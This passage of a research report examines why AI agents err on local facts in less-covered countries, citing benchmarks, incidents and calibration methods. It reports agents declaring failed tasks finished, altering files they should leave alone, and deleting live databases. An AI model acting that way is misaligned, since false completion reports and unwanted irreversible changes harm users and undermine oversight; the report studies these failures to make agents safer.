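For 149 of the tasks, Zhou and colleagues made a second version in which something changed partway through, such as a restaurant closing, traffic slowing a route, or the user lowering the budget. The nine models' average success rate fell from 19.1% to 5.7%, and to 4.0% when unrelated events also took place. With only the relevant changes, Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 26.2% to 14.1%, while Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 22.8% to 2.7%.

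Depending on the model, the agents made between 72% and 95% of their queries in the first third of the simulated time. They looked up the affected place or requirement after a relevant change in only about a fifth of runs. Claude Opus 5, for example, checked a London restaurant called The Buttery at 11:14 and chose it for a group dinner. The restaurant closed for a private event at 11:22. At 12:30 the agent confirmed the booking plan without checking again.

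Even when agents saw all the relevant changes, they made the right decision in fewer than half of runs. When three of the models received every relevant update automatically, their average success rose from 7.2% to 16.3%, still below the 21.9% they achieved before anything changed. Strict marking again lowered the scores, because agents also had to reproduce each notice word for word. Gemini 3.7 Flash made the right final decision in 17.4% of the changed tasks, compared with its official score of 14.1%, so the wording rule explains only a small part of that model's drop.

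A registration can take weeks, and in that time the office may raise its fee or replace its form. An agent that checks only at the start will miss these changes in any country. In the simulation, a diligent agent could always find out about a relevant change, because every one was announced in a notice or message. The mechanic's registry, however, may post a new fee only on a sheet of paper by the counter, where an agent can't see it.

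### The same websites in five languages

The six mock websites from Monjur and colleagues give the clearest measurement of how language affects agents. Each site had 75 text-based tasks. Some required the agent to find information, others to change something, such as cancelling an order, and a few were impossible, which the agent had to recognize. The table, which omits two smaller Gemma models, gives each model's success rate in English and the change in percentage points in the other languages.

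| Model | English | Bengali | Hindi | Urdu | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.4% | −3.7 | −1.5 | −4.0 | −7.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.3% | −7.3 | −6.6 | −9.3 | −16.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.6% | −11.2 | −8.9 | −15.6 | −14.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 64.2% | −14.4 | −10.4 | −15.1 | −33.3 |
| Gemma3-27B | 52.9% | −9.8 | −12.2 | −11.1 | −18.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.9% | −16.0 | −11.6 | −12.7 | −34.5 |

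Three models performed almost equally well in English but differed widely in Amharic. GPT-5.6 Luna's failure rate more than doubled, from 14.7% to 31.3%, while Gemini's rose from 13.6% to 20.9%. An English test would therefore be a poor way to choose an agent for Ethiopia. The Amharic sites used Western numerals, so unfamiliar numerals can't explain the higher failure rates. All the models ran at their lowest reasoning settings. More reasoning would probably raise the scores, but it's unclear whether it would narrow the gaps between languages.

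The losses also depended on the website. In Urdu, half of GPT-6 Luna's loss came from the online shop, where its success rate fell from 90.7% to 44.0%. The government portal is closer to the mechanic's errand, since its users submit applications, pay bills and look up fees. On the portal, Gemini's success rate fell from 76.0% in English to 73.3% in Amharic, a difference of only two tasks, while GPT-5.6 Luna's fell from 77.3% to 64.0%.

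These comparisons isolate the effect of language, since almost nothing else changes between versions, but they don't test local knowledge. The agent starts on the right website, so it never has to know which office handles workshops, find that office's site or notice that a page belongs to another country. On a real errand in Ethiopia, it could struggle with both the language and the local rules, and the losses in the table would reflect only the language.

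Monjur and colleagues also tried to reduce the losses with further training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma3-12B on 15 tasks per website in all five languages and tested them on the other 60. At each step, the model proposed eight actions and received a reward for those with the same effect as the action in a correct solution. Success rose by about 5% overall, with larger gains in the other four languages than in English. They take this as a sign that the models improved at the languages themselves, which is possible. But the models were trained and tested on the same six websites, so they may have learned where things were on Bengali or Amharic pages. Testing them on new websites would settle the question. Either way, the gain is small compared with Llama's loss of 34.5 points in Amharic.

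### Local conventions in office work

An agent can understand the language of a request and still follow another country's conventions. Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this with everyday office work in *WorldBench*, a benchmark unrelated to the 2024 test of national statistics with the same name. Its 1,600 tasks cover the United States, Britain and six other settings, in Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, French, German and Chinese. Each task involves an imaginary person, such as an administrator in Lyon who has to check a mileage claim, update a spreadsheet and email the treasurer. To succeed, the agent had to do the work correctly and leave every unrelated file unchanged.

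The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 49.2% of tasks overall, including 58.4% in the American setting and 38.6% in the Chinese one. The researchers read 400 failed attempts by various models and found that wrong local conventions accounted for 6.8% of failures in English and 21.4% in the other languages. Typical examples were an American date order in an Italian document and a decimal point where the country uses a comma. If the same shares applied to Gemini, these errors would explain about 9 points of the 11-point gap between its average in English and its lower average in the other languages.

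Some of these errors are harmless. The administrator's colleagues in Lyon would understand "42.56 EUR", although the automatic check accepts only "42,56". Other errors could cause trouble. The date 04/05 means 5 April in the United States and 4 May in Italy, so someone could misread a deadline and miss it, which can invalidate an application.

Ranaldi and colleagues caution that language alone may not explain the gaps, because they wrote separate tasks for each setting and some sets may be harder. No model's scores differed by more than two points between the two English settings, Britain and the United States. But both countries have extensive web coverage, so a large gap would have been surprising. The benchmark has no setting in Africa or South Asia.

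### Where the agent runs and which pages it can open

The evidence that an agent's results depend on where it runs comes from an audit by Akkil and colleagues of *WebVoyager*, a popular benchmark of 643 tasks on live websites. They found that sites such as Amazon change their language with the visitor's location, and that some tasks depend on the local time, such as finding a locksmith who is "open now". They did not run the same agent from several countries, so their work doesn't show how large the effect is. Published scores don't show this either, because only three of the 11 evaluations they list report where the agent ran, which was India in two cases and the United States in the other.

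Akkil and colleagues recommend running tests through an American internet address. This makes scores easier to compare, but the scores then measure how agents perform on the web as an American visitor sees it. Developers who want to know how well an agent will work for the mechanic would also have to test it from his country.

Small differences in what a site displays could matter a great deal. When Monjur and colleagues added a cookie notice and an advertisement to their mock websites, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's success rate fell from 86.4% to about 11% in English and from 79.1% to about 13% in Amharic, so the interruptions reduced success far more than the change of language did. GPT-6 Luna did better with the interruptions, scoring about 64% in both languages. Accepting the advertisement's offer ended the task in failure, and the published scores don't separate the advertisement's effect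 from that of the cookie notice. Still, an agent that has only encountered American versions of websites might have trouble with a consent notice in Europe.

*AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents handle barriers that retrying cannot remove, such as dead links, login pages and paywalls. It also names geographic restrictions as a barrier that agents meet on the open web. In some of its 855 tasks, the agent can find the same information elsewhere, but in others it can find only misleading look-alikes and should report the barrier or ask the user for help. Average success fell from 89.4% without barriers to 43.7% with them. Agents often accepted look-alikes, rarely asked the user for help when only the user could open the page, and wasted steps on retries.

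The drop doesn't measure a difference between places. Part of it reflects the scoring, which also fails an agent that gets the right answer by breaking a site's access rules. But such barriers could be harder to overcome where few other pages repeat the information. If the mechanic's registry blocks foreign visitors and his agent runs abroad, the only alternative might be an old copy in a web archive or a neighbouring province's fee list. He could probably open the registry's page on his own phone if the agent asked him to.

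### Visible failures and wrong actions that look finished

Success rates don't distinguish between failures that the user notices and failures that look like successes. If the registry's website rejects the mechanic's card with an error message, he knows that he has to try something else. If the agent registers the workshop with the wrong municipality, he gets a receipt and may believe that he is registered until an inspector tells him otherwise.

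Monjur and colleagues give an example of the second kind from their online shop. In English, the agent set a price limit and chose a suitable product. In Bengali, it found the right type of product but skipped the price filter and chose one that broke the user's limit. The order was otherwise valid, so it would not have triggered an error on the website. Their published results don't show how many of the losses in each language were of this kind.

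The office tasks give a better idea of how common such failures are. Gemini 3.1 Pro declared the task finished at the end of 88% of its attempts, but only 49.2% of its attempts succeeded, so it declared at least three-quarters of its failed attempts finished. The weakest model, EuroLLM-9B, did so in at most two-fifths of its failed attempts, because it usually ran out of steps first. Better models fail less often, but their failures may be harder to notice.

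Even a user who checks the result can miss some of the damage. In about 10% of all tasks, Gemini did what the user asked but also changed something it should have left alone. In one Italian task, the agent had to mark a building permit case as expired in the current register. It first made the change in an old copy, then found the current register and made the change there too, but left the false entry in the old copy.

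The registry's website might catch only a wrong form or a wrong payment method, and the agent might give up when this happens. In that case, if the agent has 95% accuracy on each of the six facts in one country, about 90% of applications there go through, and 19% of those contain an error. If it has 80% accuracy in another country, 64% go through, and 59% of those contain an error. Users in both countries get receipts that look the same, even though most of the applications that go through in the second country are faulty.

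## Reports from real use

An agent's mistake becomes a news story only if someone notices it, traces it to AI and tells a reporter. A mechanic with a receipt from the wrong municipality may never learn that AI caused the error. Reports are also most likely to come from countries where many people use agents, and there seem to be few of those.

### Where agents are used

*How are AI agents used?* collected 177,436 tools that developers had published by February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to websites, files and other software. Developers bundle these tools into packages, and the download records for 528 packages include the downloading machine's country. About half of the downloads in the year to October 2025 went to the United States, which has about 5% of the world's workers. Western Europe had about 20%, China and Singapore 5% each, and South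 Korea 2.3%. Most other countries had less than 2% each. The paper's conclusion, however, gives the American share as 57%, and one of its tables gives China's as 11%.

The country records all come from PyPI, a repository of Python software that is most popular in the West, so they probably understate use elsewhere. They count installations, so a company that sets up a new virtual machine every hour may be counted many times, while someone who switches on a ready-made connector in a chatbot isn't counted at all. They also record where the machine is, not where its user is. If the mechanic's agent ran on a rented server in Virginia, its downloads would count as American, and Singapore's large share may likewise reflect its data centres. The records also don't show where developers built the tools. About 90% of downloads were for software development and other IT work, so few of these agents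 were dealing with a registry.

Other data in the paper support this. Customers billed in the United States accounted for 47% of the text processed by OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Use of the Claude chatbot was more widely spread, with 26% in the United States and more than half outside both the United States and Europe. People in less-covered countries are therefore more likely to encounter a chatbot's errors than an agent's, at least for now.

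This concentration affects which failures become known. Suppose half of all agent tasks take place in one country, where 5% fail, and 1% take place in another, where 15% fail. Out of 10,000 tasks worldwide, the first country has 250 failures and the second has 15. Even if reporters in both countries were equally likely to hear of a failure, the first would produce about 17 times as many stories, though its failure rate is a third as high.

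### Places and events that did not exist

In July 2025, the website of Tasmania Tours, an Australian travel company, recommended Weldborough Hot Springs as one of the seven best hot-spring experiences in Tasmania. Weldborough is a remote former mining village with a cold river and no hot springs. Kristy Probert, who owns the hotel there, began getting questions about the springs in September, according to *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs* (Ralphs, 2026). Soon she was getting about five calls a day, and two or three people a day came looking for the springs. *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring* (Saueurs, 2026) reports that a group of 24 travellers from the mainland made a detour for them.

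Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, covered the story in January 2026. The company's owner told the ABC that an outside marketing firm had used AI and that the article had gone online unreviewed while he was abroad. Neither report names the AI system. The company later said that online hate had badly hurt its business.

Thin coverage probably did more to help this error survive than to cause it. The same list included Liaweenee, which Saueurs notes the article described as the coldest place in Australia. This suggests that the system couldn't find enough hot springs to match the seven in the title. A model asked for the seven best hot springs in London would have the same problem, but many readers would know that London has none, while few people know Weldborough. Once online, the article also resembled the lone false pages that Guerra and colleagues published, because an agent searching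 for the springs might have found it and nothing to contradict it.

The evidence for a similar case in Peru is weaker. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1636* (2026), two tourists set out around September 2025 for the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", which does not exist. One had paid nearly $160 to reach a rural road near Mollepata, without a guide. Miguel Ángel Góngora Meza, who runs a trekking company, overheard and stopped them, then told the BBC. The database lists ChatGPT only as the alleged source, and its editors created the record in August 2026, more than ten months after the first press report.

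Humantay is a real mountain and lake in the area, so the canyon fits the conjecture that models fill gaps with typical details. A model trained on text about many sacred sites in the Andes could easily invent another and give it a real name. It could also invent a medieval chapel on a real London street, and one anecdote can't show which error is more likely. Researchers could find out by asking models for little-known sights in both places and counting the ones that don't exist.

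Saueurs also describes two travellers in Japan, whose case the BBC reported in 2025. They used ChatGPT to plan a sunset hike, and it gave them the wrong operating hours for the ropeway down, so they were stuck at the top in the dark. Of these cases, this is the closest to the mechanic's fee, since the ropeway was real and only a small practical detail was wrong. Japan has a great deal of web text, and operating hours change everywhere, so a visitor to London could have had the same problem with a closing time, though with less serious consequences than on a mountain.

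A case from Romania is a better candidate for an error caused by thin coverage. According to the OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Leads Tourists to Nonexistent Festival in Romania* (2026), thousands of people travelled to Jurilovca after answers from ChatGPT and other systems indicated that the Borșului Lipovenesc Festival was taking place there in 2026, although nobody had organized it that year. An AI system wrote the OECD's summary from press coverage, so the number of travellers needs checking against the original reports.

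If the festival took place in earlier years, old pages about it would have supported a "yes", and a village may never announce that an event is not happening. The cancellation of a large London festival would produce news stories, refund notices and complaints that a search could find. The models may still have been wrong to treat past editions as proof of a new one, but in London they would have had more chances to correct the mistake.

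A Malaysian case often cited alongside these has a different cause. In June 2025, an elderly couple travelled to see a cable car that existed only in a video, apparently AI-generated. The video's maker could have set it anywhere, so the case is not evidence of what models know about Malaysia. In the British magazine *Which? Travel*, Leach describes similar posts that lure people to fictional attractions and events.

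### Invented references in official documents

On 10 April 2026, South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, published a draft national AI policy for public comment. Two weeks later, journalists who had checked its 67 references reported in News24's *Govt’s draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) that at least six were fictitious. The department at first called these "minor referencing discrepancies". SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) reports that Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April, saying the failure had compromised its integrity and credibility.

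Peyton, reporting for Reuters, quotes him as calling unverified AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation". He did not name a system. The formal withdrawal came on 12 June, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). The new draft is due before cabinet by March 2027, and the public can comment only after that, according to van Rooyen's *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (2026). The six bad references therefore contributed to a delay of about a year.

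All five of the fictitious articles that News24 describes were supposedly about South Africa or Africa, and four were attributed to real journals. One was listed as pages 207–217 of the *South African Journal of Philosophy*, whose managing editor said it had published no such article. Most references in a South African policy would concern South Africa anyway, so the titles don't show that a shortage of real research on South African AI law made invention more likely.

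The same thing has happened in much better-covered places, so the South African error clearly could have happened in London. Rest of World lists an American government report on children's health that cited nonexistent studies, reports with false citations that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for governments in Australia and Canada, and two reports from the European Union's cybersecurity agency. In one of the European reports, 26 of 492 footnotes (5%) were wrong, compared with at least 9% of the South African references. The rates are not directly comparable, because the authors may have used AI differently and checked its output to different degrees. In a controlled test, researchers would ask one model for ten articles on AI law in South Africa and ten on AI law in Britain, then count how many in each set exist.

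Invented sources did more direct damage in India, where they helped to decide people's cases. The Supreme Court later set aside tribunal rulings that relied on fake AI-generated precedents and directed the Bar Council to write guidelines on AI, according to the OECD's *Indian Supreme Court Overturns Rulings Based on Fake AI-Generated Legal Precedents* (2026), another AI-written summary, dated 2 July. It is again unclear whether models invent Indian precedents more readily than English ones.

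### What case reports can establish

These cases show that people have lost time and money because of false local information from AI. In some, the cause is known: travellers relied on an unreviewed article, and officials didn't look up the references in their own drafts. But the cases give no error rate, because nobody counted the itineraries that led to real places. They also don't allow a fair comparison between countries, because no two involve the same request about different places. Anne Hardy, a tourism researcher, told CNN that research suggests 90% of AI-generated itineraries contain mistakes, but that figure doesn't help much without a definition of a mistake or a breakdown by place.

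The kind of error also affects whether it comes to light. The hot springs became news partly because dozens of people made the same mistake and turned up at one hotel. A wrong registration fee may affect a single mechanic, who may blame the clerk. News coverage therefore favours strange, public and repeated errors over ones like an outdated form.

In all of these cases, a person or an institution acted on an AI system's output, but agents have also done harm directly. *How are AI agents used?* cites accidents in which agents deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, though it does not link them to poor knowledge of a place. The accidents still show what an agent can do when it has permission to make irreversible changes, whatever the cause of its mistake.

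### An audit of election answers

An audit can supply the error rate that news stories lack, because the researchers choose the questions in advance and count correct answers as well as errors. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) is an audit done for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a non-profit that studies extremism and disinformation. In June 2026, the researchers asked six models 15 practical questions about voting in each of ten American states, once in English and once in Spanish. Seven questions were the same for every state, and the other eight concerned the state's own rules. The models could search the web. A language model flagged possible errors, and seven analysts then compared the 1,800 answers with reference answers drawn from official sources.

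In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete. Another 16% were essentially correct but incomplete or unclear, and 12% were outdated or wrong. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84%. The other four models scored between 61% and 66%. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

Four questions caused particular trouble, with seven to nine of the 12 answers to each outdated or wrong. Three of them involved rules that had recently changed:

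| State | Outdated rule in the answers | Rule at the time of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Voters have five business days after Election Day to resolve a signature problem | They have five calendar days |
| Minnesota | A witness to an absentee ballot must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary | Any US citizen aged 18 or older can be a witness |
| Pennsylvania | A missing or wrong date on the envelope is enough to invalidate a mail ballot | A date error alone is not enough |

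For the election on 3 November 2026, the Arizona error would move the deadline from Sunday 8 November to Tuesday 10 November, so a voter who relied on the later date could act two days too late.

Thin coverage of the United States can't explain these errors. Extensive coverage may have contributed, because pages written over many years still state the old rule after the law changes. De la Fuente and colleagues suspect that current information about Arizona was hard to find, since no model got more than 70% of its answers there fully right. In Ohio, the share ranged from 30% to 83% depending on the model, which suggests the information was available and some models used it badly.

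Answers also depended on how specific the question was. Utah asks for four digits of an identification number on mail ballots, but in 2026 officials could still verify a ballot without them by checking its signature. When the question was about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained the alternative. An agent that has to register a workshop is given the broader kind of question, because nobody tells it which exceptions to look up.

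De la Fuente and colleagues also found that models often gave definite answers when the rule was conditional or had recently changed. Answers without a citation, which probably came from memory, were complete only a third of the time. The models did much better with leading questions built on false claims about elections, refuting the false claim 91% of the time in English. Journalists have fact-checked many of those claims, while a change to a signature deadline gets less attention.

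Switching to Spanish reduced the share of accurate and complete answers from 71% to 55%, although the places and rules stayed the same. About two-thirds of the loss came from incomplete answers. In Minnesota the share fell from 77% to 50%, so a voter's language could make more difference there than moving between most pairs of states.

The researchers chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies, so the error rates are not estimates for the whole country. They asked each question only once per language and model, and they reached five of the six models through developers' interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards in the consumer apps. A second audit, by the States United Democracy Center (2026), examined nearly 1,000 answers from late 2025 and early 2026. It found that AI platforms had improved but still directed voters to their state's official election website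 less than half the time.

Neither audit included a country with little web coverage, so they cannot show how much worse the answers would be there. De la Fuente and colleagues point out that elections attract far more official guidance and news coverage than other civic procedures. Business registration rarely gets that attention, even in Ohio. Auditors could measure the effect of place by asking the same models the seven standard questions, adapted to local law, before elections in several countries, and adding a few about registering a business.

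## How an agent's confidence and autonomy should vary with place

An agent that has found a fee for the mechanic's workshop can pay it at once, check it first or leave the payment to a person. The best choice depends on how likely the fee is to be right, how much harm a wrong payment would do and how much time or money a check would take. The agent can use the same decision rule in every country, as long as it accurately estimates for each country how likely the fee is to be right.

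### When to act and when to check

Let *p* be the probability that the planned action is right, *B* the benefit of a right action, *C* the harm of a wrong one and *k* the cost of a check. Acting at once is worth, on average,

$$pB-(1-p)C$$

Suppose a check always reveals whether the action is right, and the agent drops the action if it is wrong. Checking first is then worth

$$pB-k$$

The benefit is the same in both cases, so it cancels out. Checking is better whenever the expected harm exceeds the cost of the check:

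$$(1-p)C>k \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p<1-\frac{k}{C}$$

Suppose registering the workshop correctly is worth 20, registering it wrongly causes harm of 180 in fines, lost fees and delay, and a check costs 5. The agent should check unless *p*, its probability of being right, is above about 0.972. An agent that reports 0.98 expects harm of 3.6, which is less than the cost of a check, so it pays without checking. If its true accuracy on such fees in this country is 0.4, paying at once is worth 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 180 = −100, while checking first would have been worth 0.4 × 20 − 5 = 3.

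In this example, acting at once is worth 103 less than checking first in the country where the agent's accuracy is 0.4. In a country where the agent is right 99% of the time, acting at once is worth 18 and checking first is worth 14.8, so an unnecessary check lowers the value by only 3.2. An agent that cannot tell these two countries apart should check every time if more than about 3% of its tasks come from the country where its accuracy is 0.4.

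The probability has to cover the whole action. An agent that is 98% sure of each of four independent facts is only 92% sure that the whole application is correct, so it should check. The decision also depends on how many errors the check catches. If it catches only half and the agent's accuracy is 0.4, checking and then paying leads to an expected loss of 51. At that accuracy, the check would have to catch about 97% of errors before paying became better than doing nothing.

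The harm from a mistake depends more on the action than on the place. A mistake in a draft application that the mechanic can correct later might do a harm of 4, which is less than the burden of a check. The agent should save the draft without checking, however little it knows about his country. It should act less autonomously mainly at steps that are hard to undo.

### Correcting confidence by region or language

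The most direct way to improve *p* is to collect questions about a region, mark the model's answers right or wrong, and fit a curve from stated confidence to actual accuracy. The agent that reports 0.98 confidence would then use 0.4 instead and check the fee. To fit this curve for registration fees, someone would first have to find the correct fee at many offices, often by telephone.

A single calibration curve may not work for everyone. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, measured calibration on exam questions in 15 languages. Llama 3 was well calibrated in English but tended to be underconfident in other languages. One shared correction barely changed its average expected calibration error (ECE), which went from 22.4% to 23.4%. The same kind of correction reduced ECE from 24.4% to 15.4% for Aya, which was overconfident in every language.

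Separate corrections fix calibration but cannot increase how many questions about one region an agent can safely answer alone. If the correction *g* always gives a higher score to an answer that had a higher score before, then

$$s_i\ge t \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad g(s_i)\ge g(t)$$

and every cut-off on the new scores selects the same answers, with the same errors among them, as some cut-off on the old ones. This is why the answered share in Grimbly's African-language test barely moved from 7.6% after recalibration.

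However, correcting confidence separately for each region can change how answers from different regions rank. If answers about the United States with 90% confidence are 90% accurate, and answers about Malawi with 95% confidence are 40% accurate, the correction rightly moves the American answers above the Malawian ones. An agent serving both countries could then answer more questions within one overall error limit, but most of the extra answers would be about the United States.

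To answer more questions about Malawi, the agent needs new information about which of its answers about Malawi are right. Some can come from inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers usually read its confidence from the last one. Zhou and colleagues found that slightly earlier layers gave better-calibrated confidence for most languages other than English. Choosing and averaging layers separately for each language raised Llama 3's AUROC from 0.64 to 0.73 but left Aya's at 0.68. With a further correction for each language, the ECE fell to 3.1% for Llama 3 and 3.5% for Aya. The method needs a small set of labelled questions per language and access to the model's internals, which outsiders rarely have for closed models. A version for countries would need labelled questions about each country.

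### Calibration for many groups at once

A question about a municipal fee in Malawi belongs to several groups, such as questions about Malawi, about municipal rules and about fees. *Multicalibration* requires confidence to match accuracy within every group on a chosen list, at each level of confidence, even when the groups overlap. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) applied it to language models in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*.

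The basic procedure starts with answers marked right or wrong. It rounds their confidence scores to a grid and measures the gap between accuracy and confidence for each combination of group and score. It then finds the combination with the largest gap, giving more weight to combinations with more answers, shifts the scores there, and repeats until no large gap remains. The groups can come from clusters of similar questions or from yes-or-no questions that a model answers about each prompt. A developer could add a question such as "Does a local government set this rule?"

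On law questions, an improved version of the procedure reduced the mean squared gap from 0.126 to 0.009. This cut the typical gap from about 36 percentage points to 9. An ordinary correction that ignored topics did almost as well, at 0.010, so most of the gain did not come from the groups. On religion questions, another ordinary method beat multicalibration. When a group has few answers, the procedure can fit chance variation instead of a real pattern. Detommaso and colleagues reduced this problem by pooling neighbouring scores and stopping early. They also warn that the guarantee holds only for prompts like those in the labelled set.

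The definition is lenient towards small groups because it allows a mean squared gap of up to α divided by the group's share of all questions. With α at 0.001, a group that makes up half of the questions can have a typical gap of about 4 points, while one that makes up 1% can have a gap of 32 points and still pass. For the guarantee to ensure a small gap for Malawi, a developer would have to make questions about it a much larger share of the question set than they are of actual use.

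*Conformal prediction* uses labelled examples to set a cut-off that keeps errors within a chosen limit. Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, applied it to biographies written by language models. They scored each claim and deleted those below the cut-off, which was set so that a target share of the shortened biographies, say 90%, contained no false claims. The guarantee held for the biographies as a whole but failed for particular groups of people. Liu and Wu then repeatedly adjusted the cut-off for whichever group had the largest error after weighting by group size. This improved the results within groups and kept the overall guarantee.

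*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that suits nested groups, such as a town within a country within a region. For each group, the method searches for the most permissive cut-off for answering that is very likely to keep the error rate within a limit. The model first applies the cut-off for the narrowest group a question belongs to, and moves to a broader group if the answer does not pass. The paper tests the method on multiple-choice exams, with questions grouped by features such as difficulty. When the mix of questions shifted, a single cut-off for all questions broke the error limit in up to 47% of trials. On one exam, the new method never broke the limit in 500 trials for the two better models, but they answered 22 to 37 percentage points fewer questions. On a harder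 exam, the method either made the model abstain on every question or still allowed slightly too many errors.

Using a broader group's cut-off is a weakness for countries with few labelled examples. Salem and colleagues drop any group with fewer than 30, so a country below that number would get the cut-off for its region or for the world. That cut-off may suit the average country in the region but still be unsafe for this one.

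Thirty examples would be far too few for the mechanic's fee, which an agent should pay without a check only if its error rate is below 1 in 36. To be 95% confident of that for one country, a developer needs 107 labelled answers, all correct. To be equally confident about 200 countries at once, using the same kind of correction as Salem and colleagues, the developer needs 295 correct answers for each country, or 59,000 in all. In most countries it would be easier to keep checking the agent's answers.

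The number of questions left unanswered may depend on the method. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) notes that stronger guarantees for groups typically lead to more abstention or fewer retained claims. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) found that varying the cut-off with a question's features made results more reliable within groups and often gave a better trade-off than one global cut-off. A varying cut-off can be strict where errors are likely and looser elsewhere.

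### Repeated answers and counts of training text

An agent can also ask itself the same question ten times and use the share of matching answers as its confidence. This needs labelled data only to turn the share into a probability. On legal questions about Los Angeles, London and Sydney, answers that recurred more often were less likely to contain hallucinations. The method worked poorly in African languages. With 10 or 40 samples per question, none of the three models Grimbly tested could match its English error rate, however small the share of questions it answered.

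Asking a model the same question repeatedly cannot expose an error that it makes every time. If the model doesn't know a local fee and substitutes one that is typical elsewhere, it may give the same wrong fee in all ten of its answers. An agent therefore has good reason to check the fee when the answers differ, but matching answers are only weak grounds for skipping the check.

*QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses counts from training text, rather than the model's own confidence, to decide when a model should search. The system first picks out the names in a question and counts how often each appears in the 4 trillion tokens used to train the open model OLMo-2. If the average is below 1,000, it searches before the model answers. After each sentence of the answer, it extracts pairs of names that the sentence links and looks for training passages containing both. If it finds none,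 it searches again and has the model rewrite the sentence.

One test question asked for the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. Because the title is rare, the system searched first, and the model then correctly named the director, Xawery Żuławski. But it invented a mother, "Anna Żuławski". That name never appeared near the director's, so the system searched for "Xawery Żuławski mother" and found Małgorzata Braunek. The query left out the suspect name, which mattered because two rival methods had searched for a director the model had invented.

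On one set of multi-step questions, OLMo-2-7B answered 20.1% correctly without search, 25.3% with the best rival method and 32.7% with QuCo-RAG. The counts also helped models whose training text is secret, raising GPT-5-chat from 50.1% to 59.7%. For names with at most ten mentions, QuCo-RAG gained 10 to 17 points over no search, while two methods that rely on the model's internal uncertainty gained almost nothing. This supports the worry that a model's own confidence is least useful for obscure subjects. But the questions and the searchable documents both came from Wikipedia, so a search could usually find the answer. Wikipedia is much less likely to list a provincial fee.

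Building the index takes 28 terabytes of storage, though Min and colleagues used a public copy. The averaging in the first step could be a problem for local facts. If "Malawi" appears a million times and the name of a town council 20 times, the average is about 500,000 and the system does not search. Using the lowest count would fix this but cause more searches. The system also matches exact spellings, so it may miss mentions of a town whose name is spelled several ways. It cannot count mentions of an office that opened after the index was built, and a passage containing both names does not prove that they are linked as claimed. Min and colleagues leave numerical claims, such as fees, for future work. They also suggest that agents could run the check before acting, though they tested it only on questions.

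### What the agent should do when it is unsure

If the mechanic has not named his country, the agent should ask. Suppose the planned fee has a 60% chance of being right if the agent guesses the country and a 90% chance if it knows. Asking then raises the value of checking first by 6, so asking is worthwhile unless the inconvenience to the mechanic outweighs that gain.

Stating the assumed place takes little effort. Before paying, the agent could show a line such as "Workshop fee, Mzuzu, Malawi, from the council's July 2026 schedule". The mechanic can then notice a wrong town or an old schedule while the payment can still be stopped, rather than on the receipt.

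Before an agent takes a step that is hard to undo, such as paying a fee, developers could require it to find a source that comes from the responsible office, names the place and is dated within the period when the fee applies. A law firm's page about a neighbouring province would fail this test, as would an undated page from the right office, even if it listed the correct fee. The requirement would not prevent mistakes caused by errors on an official page, and it would stop the agent from paying wherever the office publishes nothing. In those places, the agent could still fill in the form and leave the payment to a person.

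A local person may be able to supply the right fee, whereas the check in the rule only reveals that a fee is wrong. Suppose a call to the registry costs 10 and always produces the right fee. It is then worth 20 − 10 = 10, whatever the agent's accuracy:

| Agent's true accuracy | Act at once | Check first | Call the registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 18 | 14.8 | 10 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 13 | 10 |
| 0.75 | −30 | 10 | 10 |
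| 0.40 | −100 | 3 | 10 |

With these figures, the agent should pay at once if its confidence is above 0.972, check if it is between 0.75 and 0.972, and ask for a call if it is below 0.75. A clerk can be wrong too, and some offices don't answer the phone, but someone else may be able to help, such as a neighbour of the mechanic who paid the same fee last month. It helps to tell that person exactly what is uncertain, because "Is the fee for one employee still 5,000?" is easier to answer well than a button marked "Approve".

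A model given the option to say it is unsure can overuse it. When Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) added "Unknown" to the possible answers to true-or-false logic questions, the accuracy of three models fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points (*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*). Adding an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" instead had much the same effect. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, the extra option changed little.

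When Ling and colleagues removed the option to abstain, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had skipped. The researchers take this as evidence that the models could answer and abstained anyway. But guessing alone would have scored 50%, so the models could have reached 66% by using knowledge to answer about a third of the questions and guessing the rest. An agent with a 66% chance of being right about the mechanic's fee should not pay it. Developers can have separate software apply the decision rule to a tested probability, so that the decision doesn't depend on the model's choice of words.

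### Raising accuracy itself

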